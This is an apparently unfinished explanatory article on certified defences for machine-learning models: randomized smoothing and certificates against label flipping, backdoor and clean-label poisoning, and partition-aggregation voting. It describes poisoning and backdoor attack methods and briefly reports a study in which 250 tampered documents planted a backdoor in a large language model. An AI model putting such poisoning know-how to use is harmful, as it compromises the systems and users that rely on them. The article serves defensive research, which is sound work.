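# Certified robustness beyond test-time perturbations: poisoned training data, distribution shift and reinforcement learning

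## How smoothing certifies a prediction against test-time perturbations

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same under every attack allowed by a threat model, which is the exact set of changes the attacker can make. In the most studied threat model, the attacker makes a test-time perturbation, a small change to an input that a trained model is about to classify. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake the sign for a yield sign.

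Researchers became interested in proofs after stronger attacks repeatedly defeated heuristic defences that had been tested only against the attacks known at the time. A certificate guarantees that a model's output is stable against every attack within its threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the output may still be wrong. Most practical methods are also incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify an input that is safe.

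### Three further settings

Test-time perturbation is only one way bad data can affect a model. In data poisoning, an attacker changes, adds or removes training examples to influence the trained model. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter that learns from its users' reports. An adversary can get a particular email past the filter by flagging legitimate messages as spam and marking spam as innocuous. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the test input. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents were enough to create a backdoor in a large language model.

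Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs used to evaluate a model and the distribution it receives in use. It does not require an attacker. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, give the examples of lighting and weather, which alter camera images by amounts that vary with time and place. A classifier that scored well on daylight photographs may do much worse at dusk or in rain.

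In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards, and its return is the total reward over an episode. If a program plays a video game from the images on the screen, an attacker who slightly alters each frame could lead it into a string of bad moves. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalises this threat as a perturbation to the agent's observation at every time step, intended to reduce the total reward. There is no single label to hold fixed, so the useful certificate here is a lower bound on the return.

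### The noisy vote

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any ordinary classifier, called the base model. To classify an image x, the new classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of many copies of x, runs the base model on each copy, and returns the most common prediction. The certificate applies to the new classifier, not to the base model.

The smoothed model resists attack because nearby inputs produce similar noisy copies. If an attacker replaces x with x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and its centre shifts by δ. When δ is small relative to σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most noisy images from one could as easily have come from the other. The base model gives the same answer to a given noisy image whichever cloud it came from, so its vote shares cannot change much.

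Lecuyer and colleagues turned this intuition into the first guarantee that scaled to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a database can change the distribution of a randomized procedure's output, treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomized procedure is private with parameters ε and κ if the probability of any set of outputs on one database is at most e^ε times its probability on a neighbouring database, plus κ. Lecuyer and colleagues proved that average scores between 0 and 1 obey the same inequality. This limits how far an attack of the permitted size can lower the top class's average score or raise any other class's. No such attack can change the prediction if the top class's average score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)κ.

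The condition is valid but loose, meaning that the vote is always more robust than the condition can show.

### The worst possible base model

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. Let pA be the probability that the base model returns the top class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. The guarantee uses only these two probabilities. Many base models fit them, and some lose more votes for A than others when the input moves from x to x + δ. If A still wins under the worst of these models, it also wins under the actual base model.

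Cohen and colleagues found the worst base model using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis testing. A statistician receives one sample and must decide which of two known distributions produced it. The lemma shows that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, the most powerful test takes the ratio of the sample's likelihoods under the two distributions and decides by whether that ratio passes a cutoff. A base model that answers "A" or "not A" on a noisy image has the same mathematical form as such a test. The worst model therefore answers "A" on the noisy images that are most likely under noise around x relative to noise around x + δ, up to a total probability of pA. These images lose the largest share of their probability when the attacker moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ.

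For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the likelihood ratio depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of δ. The worst model is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and the rival class on the far side.

That reduces a problem in hundreds of thousands of dimensions to a problem about one bell curve. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The flat boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre towards it by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), leaves A with a probability of at least

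Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the mirror image of the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

A keeps its lead as long as the first expression is larger than the second, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖ is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the certified radius, the largest attack size for which the proof covers the prediction. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.5 would cut the top class's share from 90% to 61%, and it would take a length of 0.64 to reach an even split. For the same values, the privacy condition of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies a radius of only about 0.2, even with the best choice of ε and κ. In an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.64 can change one pixel by nearly two thirds of its range, or a thousand pixels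 by about 2% each.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, the proof gives a linear base model with the same pA and pB whose vote changes under that perturbation. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the base model than pA and pB. When the base model is linear and has two classes, R equals the distance to its decision boundary. Neural networks have curved boundaries, and their vote may be stable in a larger region than the certified one.

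For a fixed pA, R grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also erases what distinguishes one class from another, which lowers pA. Cohen and colleagues trained the base model on noisy images to limit this drop. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, though dimension does limit certification for other kinds of noise and attack.

### Estimating the probabilities

The theorem uses the true values of pA and pB. Computing them exactly would require integrating the Gaussian over the regions where the neural network returns each class, which nobody can do for a large network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that experimenters have to estimate these values from samples and apply confidence bounds before they report a radius.

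Cohen and colleagues' procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then a fresh batch of 100,000 to estimate how often the classifier predicts that class. It uses a fresh batch because a class picked for doing well in one batch will tend to look too strong in that batch. The procedure uses the second count to compute a lower confidence bound on pA, sets pB to one minus that bound, and reports the resulting radius. If the bound is not above one half, it abstains. With the error rate α set to 0.001, the chance of returning a radius within which the vote is not stable is at most 0.1%. This chance comes only from the noise draws, so the attacker cannot raise it by choosing a different perturbation.

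Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose the base model classifies all n noisy copies as A. If the true probability of A were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so at error rate α the data cannot rule out any p above α^(1/n). For n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, this lower bound on p is 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.23. The same limit applies to a base model that returns A on every image, even though its true radius is infinite. Increasing n to 100,000 raises the limit only to about 1.91, so using a hundred times as many samples increases the radius by about 55%.

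Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying all 50,000 at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a class without a radius takes less computation because a hundred noisy copies of the image may be enough, but with so few the vote is sometimes too close to determine a winner. In one ImageNet test, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius. It cannot change the winner of the ideal vote, but it can narrow the margin so much that the classifier, which relies on a sampled vote, abstains most of the time.

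### Single predictions and averages

Researchers summarise a defence with one number, its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a proof that no attack up to a given size can change the prediction. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images, choosing the best noise level for each attack size.

Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 0.1% that random guessing would score. Adding more noise reduces accuracy on clean images, which was 67% with σ = 0.25, the best setting for the smallest radius, and 44% with σ = 1, the best setting for the largest. These figures are from 2019, and later work has improved on them mostly by raising pA. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*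 (2025), the strongest results have come from putting a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier.

Certified accuracy counts pointwise certificates, each of which guarantees one prediction. It is therefore a lower bound on accuracy on that test set, even if the attacker designs a separate perturbation for every image. Other guarantees apply only to average accuracy. Kumar and colleagues, for example, bound how far accuracy can fall over a whole shifted distribution, but their bound doesn't identify which images the model will get wrong. It does cover cases that a fixed radius does not, because an attacker or a natural change such as weather may alter some images a great deal and others hardly at all, provided the average change stays within the limit.

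Averaging the guarantee over inputs can also save computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on ImageNet at the small radius of 0.14. Ordinary smoothing used 2,000 runs of the model per image and certified 70% of images, with 56% both certified and correct. The paper's alternative approved 56% of images with a single run per image for the certification step, plus 50 to obtain the label. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has flipped the prediction. This guarantee holds for the population as a whole and may fail badly for a particular class or subgroup.

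An average guarantee is not good enough for some uses. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) gives the examples of loans and parole, where such a guarantee still leaves some people misjudged and does not identify them. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose pointwise certificates instead, which rule out tampering as the cause of a decision. They acknowledge that a certified decision can still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without tampering too.

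### What the proof requires

Very little in this argument is specific to images or neural networks, as Rosenfeld and colleagues made explicit. It applies to any function that returns 0 or 1 and to two probability distributions over its inputs, one for the original situation and one for the situation after the attack. If the function returns its majority answer with probability p under the original distribution, it has the same majority answer under the other, provided the two distributions are close enough. How close they must be depends only on p.

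One version of the rule, which Rosenfeld and colleagues take from earlier work, applies to any pair of distributions. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how badly one distribution describes samples from another, and requires the divergence to be at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). For Gaussian noise, the divergence is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the rule certifies a radius of about 0.51, roughly a fifth smaller than the 0.64 from the exact argument. This loss is modest, given that the rule works with any noise.

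The two distributions must overlap, however. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved in *RAB* that this kind of argument can certify nothing if the distributions have no outcomes in common, because a single sample is then enough to identify which one produced it. For example, with noise drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1, the argument cannot certify any shift larger than 1.

The function can be the whole process of training a classifier instead of an already trained one. Its input is then a training set together with a test example, its output is the predicted label, and the noise is added to the training set. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, observe that the principle is the same for one noisy image and for an entire randomized data set. But the calculation is harder if the randomization also picks a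 random subset of the examples, because the noise distribution becomes a mixture over an enormous number of possible subsets, and the likelihood ratio needed for the Neyman-Pearson argument is usually intractable.

The proof also assumes that the attacked distribution is a Gaussian with a fixed new centre. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where an attacker can choose each perturbation in response to what has happened so far in the episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an adaptive version of the lemma for this case.

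A vote over noisy images takes thousands of runs of one trained model. When the smoothed function includes training, each run requires training a new model, so Rosenfeld judged the direct approach hopeless.

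## The case for adding noise to the training data

Training and prediction together form one function of the data set, so a defender can certify its output by adding noise to the training data and taking a vote over the resulting models' predictions. The type of noise determines which attacks the certificate covers. Random label flips protect against an attacker who changes labels, and Gaussian noise on the training images protects against one who alters pixels. For label flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues chose a classifier simple enough that they could bound the result of the vote without training a new model for each one cast.

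### Flipping labels at random

In this threat model, the attacker may change up to r of the n training labels but not the training inputs. The attacker knows the data and the learning algorithm, and may choose a different set of r labels for each test input. With two classes, the defender flips each label independently with probability q, less than one half.

Suppose that Y₁ is the set of labels the defender received and Y₂ is a set that differs from it in r places. The noise turns each into a probability distribution over label sets. Because the flips are independent, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is the sum of the divergences for the individual labels. A label on which Y₁ and Y₂ agree contributes nothing. Where they differ, one distribution gives the label 1 with probability 1 − q and the other gives it with probability q, so that label contributes

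(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q) + q ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

The total divergence is r times this amount. The general rule for any pair of distributions allows a divergence of at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), where p is the majority's share of the vote, so the certificate holds for

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 0.99, the numerator is −3.23. At q = 0.1 the denominator is −3.52, so the bound is 0.92 and the rule certifies no flips. At q = 0.3 it certifies 4 flips, and at q = 0.4 it certifies 19. So a useful certificate at a 99% vote share needs heavy noise. But at q = 0.4 the noise makes two in five of each model's training labels wrong, and 99% of the models must still agree.

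Part of the problem is that the closed formula is loose. Suppose again that q = 0.1 and one label is changed. In the worst case, the noise flipped the attacker's target label in all of the 1% of noisy label sets that lead to the losing answer. Changing that label makes these sets nine times as likely, so the losing answer's share rises to 9% and the majority answer still wins. With two changed labels, the factor is 81 and the losing answer can win. The exact argument therefore certifies one flip where the closed formula certifies none. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the exact argument certifies about twice as many flips in general, though it requires a lot of computation beforehand.

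Noise masks an attacker's label changes less effectively when there are more classes. With ten classes, if the noise flips a label to one of the other nine at random, each label the attacker changes adds 3.9 to the divergence at q = 0.1, compared with 1.8 for two classes. The noise rarely produces the wrong label the attacker chose, so the two distributions overlap less.

### Bounding the vote without holding it

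Rosenfeld and colleagues used least-squares regression, which fits a linear function of the input's features to labels coded as 0 and 1, and predicts 1 when the function's value is at least one half. For a given test input x, the value of this function is a weighted sum of the training labels, α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ. The weights are

α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x)ᵀ,

where X holds the features of the training examples, h(x) holds those of the test input, and λ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty on large coefficients. The labels do not appear in this formula, so neither the noise nor the attacker can change the weights. The defender computes them once, and "retraining" on a new set of noisy labels only means adding up a different sum.

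The defender could now sample noisy label sets cheaply, but even that is unnecessary. The Chernoff inequality limits how often a sum of independent random terms can fall far below its average. If S is the weighted sum, then for every t > 0

P(S ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) · E[e^(−tα₁y₁)] · … · E[e^(−tαₙyₙ)].

Each expectation is an average of two numbers with weights q and 1 − q. A standard numerical method finds the t that minimizes the right-hand side, and the result is an upper bound on the share of models that answer 0. The certificate is then deterministic, with no chance of failure from sampling. If neither answer's share has an upper bound below one half, the classifier still makes a prediction but certifies zero flips.

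This also changes the conclusion about heavy noise. Sampling 1,000 models can establish a vote share of at most about 0.993, whereas the Chernoff bound can establish that the losing share is extremely small. Very light noise therefore works best on some data sets, because the classifier stays accurate and the near-unanimous vote makes up for the small overlap between the distributions. For example, with q = 0.0001, certifying 23 flips by the closed formula requires a losing share below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library for such numbers, and the calculation became too slow below q = 0.0001.

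The features must be learned without the suspect labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues either took them from networks trained on different classes or learned them from the images without labels. The certificate does not cover poisoning of the data used to learn the features.

### How many flips the method certifies

The method did best on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish from ImageNet. An attacker needed at most 23 flips to change an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of the test images. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips and 52% at 100 flips, which is more than 5% of the training set.

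Heavy noise worked better for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The training set has 13,007 images. The rows below give guarantees, except for the undefended figures, which are accuracies under a simple attack and could be lower under a stronger one.

| Labels flipped | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
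| Certified, q = 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Certified, q = 0.45 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |

A classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "7" would get about 50% in every column. The 59.5% at 2,000 flips is a small gain over that, and the q = 0.3 classifier scores lower than the constant answer there.

Results were weaker on harder tasks. On all ten MNIST digits, with features learned without labels, certified accuracy was 57% at one flipped label and 52% at 100. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 72% at one flip, 62% at 100 and 45% at 200. It stayed above the 10% expected from guessing up to 427 flips, or just under 1% of the training set. On 25,000 film reviews, certified accuracy with the best setting was 54% at 100 flips and 48% at 200, the latter lower than always giving the same answer would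 score.

Little of this weakness comes from looseness in the proof. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels that contributed most to the weighted sum. On the digits 1 and 7, its accuracy under this attack was within 10 percentage points of its certified accuracy. The method is limited more by its need for a linear classifier on fixed features.

Later work has removed part of that restriction without using noise. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a very wide neural network behaves like a simpler model that compares the test input with each training example. With strong enough regularization, the network's prediction is again a sum of labels with weights that the attacker cannot change, so they could calculate exactly how many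 label flips would change the prediction. On CIFAR-10 they certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flips, compared with about 500 for a vote over models trained on separate pieces of the data. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

Rose and Oprea trained models on small random samples of the data and found that adding label noise improved the certificates only on two-class tasks, which is another reason to doubt label noise as a general tool. Corrupting a label does much more damage than adding noise to an image, because a noisy image keeps most of the original information, while the label is the learner's only source of information about what the image shows.

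### Noise on every training image

A backdoor attacker usually changes pixels as well as labels. RAB, a training procedure from Weber and colleagues, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image, trains a model on the noisy set, and repeats this to build an ensemble that predicts by vote.

A training set of n images with d pixels each is one long list of nd numbers, so the Gaussian theorem applies to it just as it does to a single image. If the attacker adds a pattern δᵢ to training image i, the vote cannot change as long as

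√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The left-hand side is the length of the whole change to the training set. If the attacker puts the same pattern δ into r images, the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r))(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The certificate can therefore cover four times as many poisoned images only if the pattern is half as strong. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous models, the radius is again 1.23, which covers a pattern of length 0.1 in up to 151 images, or a pattern of length 1 in one image.

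Applying the theorem directly gave poor accuracy, because the models had trained only on noisy images and then had to classify a clean one. Adding fresh random noise to the test image would have introduced a second source of randomness and weakened the bound. Weber and colleagues instead hashed each trained model's file into a string of digits and used that string as the seed for one noise pattern. Each model adds its own pattern to every image it classifies. Because the model fully determines the pattern, the pattern counts as part of the base model and the certificate still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

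### What Weber and colleagues measured

The experiments were small in some ways that affect how to interpret the results. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (60 and 50 images, respectively) and 1% for ImageNette. They trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, with σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the others. The triggers were a single altered pixel, four altered pixels, and a faint noise pattern blended over the whole image, each with length 0.1. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a trigger of that length can change one pixel of a greyscale image by a tenth of the range.

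Such small fine-tuning sets help the certificate because they limit how many images an attacker can poison. On MNIST, a unanimous vote would certify a prediction against a trigger of length 0.1 added to all 60 images. On CIFAR-10, where the noise is lighter, it would certify against the same size of trigger in 24 of the 50 images.

Weber and colleagues computed certified accuracy only on test inputs where the attack had fooled an ordinarily trained model, so the ordinary model necessarily scores 0%. On these inputs, RAB's certified accuracy was 23–24% on MNIST, 24–25% on CIFAR-10 and 9–16% on ImageNette. RAB lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about four percentage points.

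These percentages describe a selected group of inputs, which may be small. In a supplementary experiment with differentially private training, triggers of length 0.1 in 2% of the training images succeeded only 0.2% of the time on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel and blended triggers succeeded 13–14% of the time.

RAB correctly classified about 40% of the selected inputs on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 30–39% on ImageNette, more than it could certify. Activation clustering, a heuristic defence that removes training images with unusual internal activations, reached 57–64% on MNIST and 45–54% on ImageNette but only 27–31% on CIFAR-10. It offers no guarantee against an attacker who designs poison to evade it.

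Weber and colleagues did not need to train many models for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which find the training examples closest to the test input and return their most common label. The noise on different training examples is independent, and the distribution of each noisy distance is known, so an algorithm can compute the exact probability of every possible vote among the neighbours. On a data set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each, this method certified 33–42% of the inputs that had fooled the ordinary classifier. On images it certified less than 2%, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows.

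### What a RAB certificate guarantees

RAB's certificate against backdoors compares two training sets while keeping the test input the same. It proves that an input containing the trigger gets the same answer whether or not the attacker's patterns were present in the training images. This is a narrower guarantee than a proof that the model ignores the trigger.

Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on ten training photographs of stop signs and relabels them as yield signs. At test time, the attacker puts the same sticker on a real stop sign. A RAB certificate guarantees that the model gives this sign the same answer it would have given after training on the ten photographs without their stickers. It does not guarantee that the answer would stay the same if the sticker were removed from the real sign. If the sticker hides part of the word "stop", the model might misclassify the sign even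 after training on data that no one has tampered with.

The ten photographs also keep their false labels in the comparison set. The formal definition removes only the patterns from the training features, although Weber and colleagues sometimes call the comparison set clean data. Any harm from the false labels therefore affects both sides of the comparison, and the certificate doesn't cover it. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that RAB can still be vulnerable to label flipping, and leave a combined defence to future work.

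The guarantee still has value. Within the radius, the attacker gains nothing by planting the pattern in the training images, the step that distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary test-time attack. Certified accuracy also counts only correct answers, so the certified inputs in the experiments got the right label.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that label noise also defends against attackers who alter images but leave the labels alone, because changing an image until it no longer matches its label is equivalent to changing the label. This claim needs a similar qualification. Their proof keeps the training features fixed, so it compares the poisoned set with one that has the same altered images and labels that fit them, not with the original data.

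Rose and Oprea retested RAB in 2026 with stronger patterns and full training sets. In their task of separating the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by a length of up to 1. RAB had no useful certified accuracy once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training images. That share is 65 images, so the total change to the training set can reach a length of about 8. Even if all 10,000 of their models agreed, the certified radius would be only about 3.2σ, so the defender would need σ above 2.5 to cover that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the digits unrecognizable.

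The difficulty with RAB is that each of its models trains on every poisoned image. Rose and Oprea's own method trains each model on a small random sample of the data, which usually contains few poisoned images. Its certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the images poisoned.

### Denoising against clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters a few training images too slightly for a person to notice and leaves all labels correct. The usual goal is to make the trained model misclassify one particular test image, which the attacker does not change. Suppose that image shows a bird, and the attacker wants the model to classify it as a dog. One technique is to alter some dog photographs until a neural network's internal representations of them are close to its representation of the bird. A model fine-tuned on these photographs learns to label that region of its representation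 space "dog", so it labels the bird "dog" too.

Gaussian noise on the training images suits clean-label poisoning better than it suits backdoors. The labels are correct and the test input is unaltered, so the comparison is between poisoned training and clean training. But classifiers trained on heavily noised images perform poorly. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) addresses this by adding the noise and then removing most of it with a ready-made diffusion model before training. The noise hides the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model restores something close to a natural photograph.

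The denoising step does not affect the proof because it is applied after the noise is added, so it counts as part of the base procedure, just as training does. To certify a prediction, the defender noises and denoises the whole training set many times, trains one model on each version, and computes the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the models' votes. The radius applies to the total change to the training set, as in RAB. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models this way in 1.7 days on one GPU, at 15 seconds per model. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased.

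Models trained on denoised data were also tested against seven published attacks, each run 100 times. Four of the attacks target a single test image and three install backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing each pixel by up to 16 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker knew, the strongest attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded every time without a defence. Denoising with σ = 0.1 reduced its success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

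The defence reduced accuracy more when the victim trained a network from scratch. Witches' Brew, an attack that alters training images so that they push the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants, succeeded 65% of the time without a defence. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 cut its success rate to 9% and lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 87%. At σ = 0.25, the attack succeeded 3% of the time and accuracy was 72%.

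Light denoising did not always help. When Hong and colleagues limited the length of each change instead of the change per pixel, the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, rose from 40.5% to 66.5% at σ = 0.1, then fell to 19.5% at σ = 0.25. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at σ = 0.1. The other two backdoor attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time without any defence, so they provide little evidence about whether denoising helps.

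Other defences did about as well as denoising against some attacks. Witches' Brew succeeded 4% of the time against differentially private training (76% model accuracy), 8% against a heuristic that adds specially computed noise (88%), and 9% against denoising at σ = 0.1 (87%). Denoising had its clearest advantage against Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded 7% of the time against differentially private training and 10% against the heuristic.

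Hong and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by changing how training starts. Starting from a network pretrained on other images raised accuracy in the Witches' Brew test from 72% to 79% at σ = 0.25, and the certificate remains valid if those images are clean. Training for ten epochs on the poisoned images before switching to denoised ones gained up to about two points. Hong and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds in this case, but the proof requires that the suspect data reach the model only after noise is added, and here the model trains directly on the poisoned images.

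In addition, the defence that stopped most attacks used one model or a handful, while a certificate requires a vote among many. The certificate does not give defenders the guarantee against backdoors that they most need, because a backdoor attacker also changes the test image. At best, it would give RAB's narrower guarantee.

The attacks were also far larger than anything the method can certify. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 16 levels is a change of length 3.5, and doing so in 500 images gives a total length of about 78. Even with σ = 1 and 10,000 unanimous models, the certified radius would be about 3.2. Hong and colleagues describe an "extremely large gap" between what they can certify and what attacks achieve, since the attacks fail even at strengths where the method certifies no predictions. They suggest that existing attacks may be far from the worst possible, or that a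 more careful proof could certify more.

Even a better proof of this kind would require the total change in pixel values to be small, but many real attackers can insert whatever images they like. Turning a single CIFAR-10 image from black to white is already a change of length 55.

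## The case for voting over separate pieces of the training data

A different kind of defence assumes the attacker can insert, delete or change training examples in any way, and limits how many of the voting models each example can influence. If each example influences only one of a thousand models, an attacker needs hundreds of examples to overturn a clear majority, whatever those examples contain.

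### One model for each piece

Levine and Feizi (2020) gave the simplest method of this kind in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA). The defender chooses a number of pieces, k, and a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a whole number. The remainder when that number is divided by k determines the example's piece. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. They trained one network on each piece and returned the class with the most votes from the k networks, breaking ties in favor of the class listed first.

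The certificate takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes r examples. Each of them belongs to exactly one piece, so at least k − r pieces stay exactly as they were. Training is deterministic, so the networks trained on those pieces also stay the same and cast the same votes. At most r votes change. Moving one vote from the winner to a rival reduces the winner's lead by two, so the attack reduces the lead by at most 2r. If the winner has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂, the winner therefore keeps its place when

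2r ≤ n₁ − n₂ − t,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The condition must hold for every rival.

For example, suppose that 150 networks vote for the winner and 60 for the runner-up, and that the winner would also win a tie. The lead is 90, so the certificate covers 45 insertions or deletions. If 45 votes switch to the runner-up, the count is 105 to 105 and the winner still wins. Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may have a different hash value and go to a different piece. Each replacement can therefore change two votes, so the certificate covers only 22 replacements.

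This certificate holds even if the data the defender computes it on already contains poison, because the guarantee works in both directions. If the attacker inserted at most 45 examples, the clean data set differs from the defender's by at most 45 examples, so training on it would have given the same prediction. The clean set contains none of the attacker's examples or their labels, whereas RAB compares the poisoned data with a set that keeps any false labels.

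The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender dealt out examples in file order, inserting one at the front would move every later example to the next piece, and all k networks could change. For the same reason, Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each piece before training and fixed each network's random seed in advance. The hash doesn't need to be secret, because the proof already assumes the worst case, in which an attacker chooses pixel sums that send each poisoned image to a different piece. Sending many poisoned images to the same piece could change only one vote.

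### How many pieces to use

With k networks, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes. Splitting the training data into more pieces raises this limit but leaves each network with less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

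| Data set | Pieces | Images per piece | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
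| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting can be accurate even when the individual networks are not. On MNIST, networks trained on about 20 digits each were right only half the time, but their errors were spread over many classes, so the vote was right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from a few images. The best median certificate there is nine images, or 0.018% of the training set, compared with 0.85% on MNIST. Even with 50 pieces, the vote was far less accurate than the undefended network that scored 92% on CIFAR-10 in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

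The best number of pieces also depends on the size of the attack. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that DPA's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20 changes to the training data was 19% with 50 pieces and 34% with 250. Using 250 pieces gives lower accuracy on clean data and against small attacks, but accuracy falls more slowly as the attack grows.

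### When only the labels are in doubt

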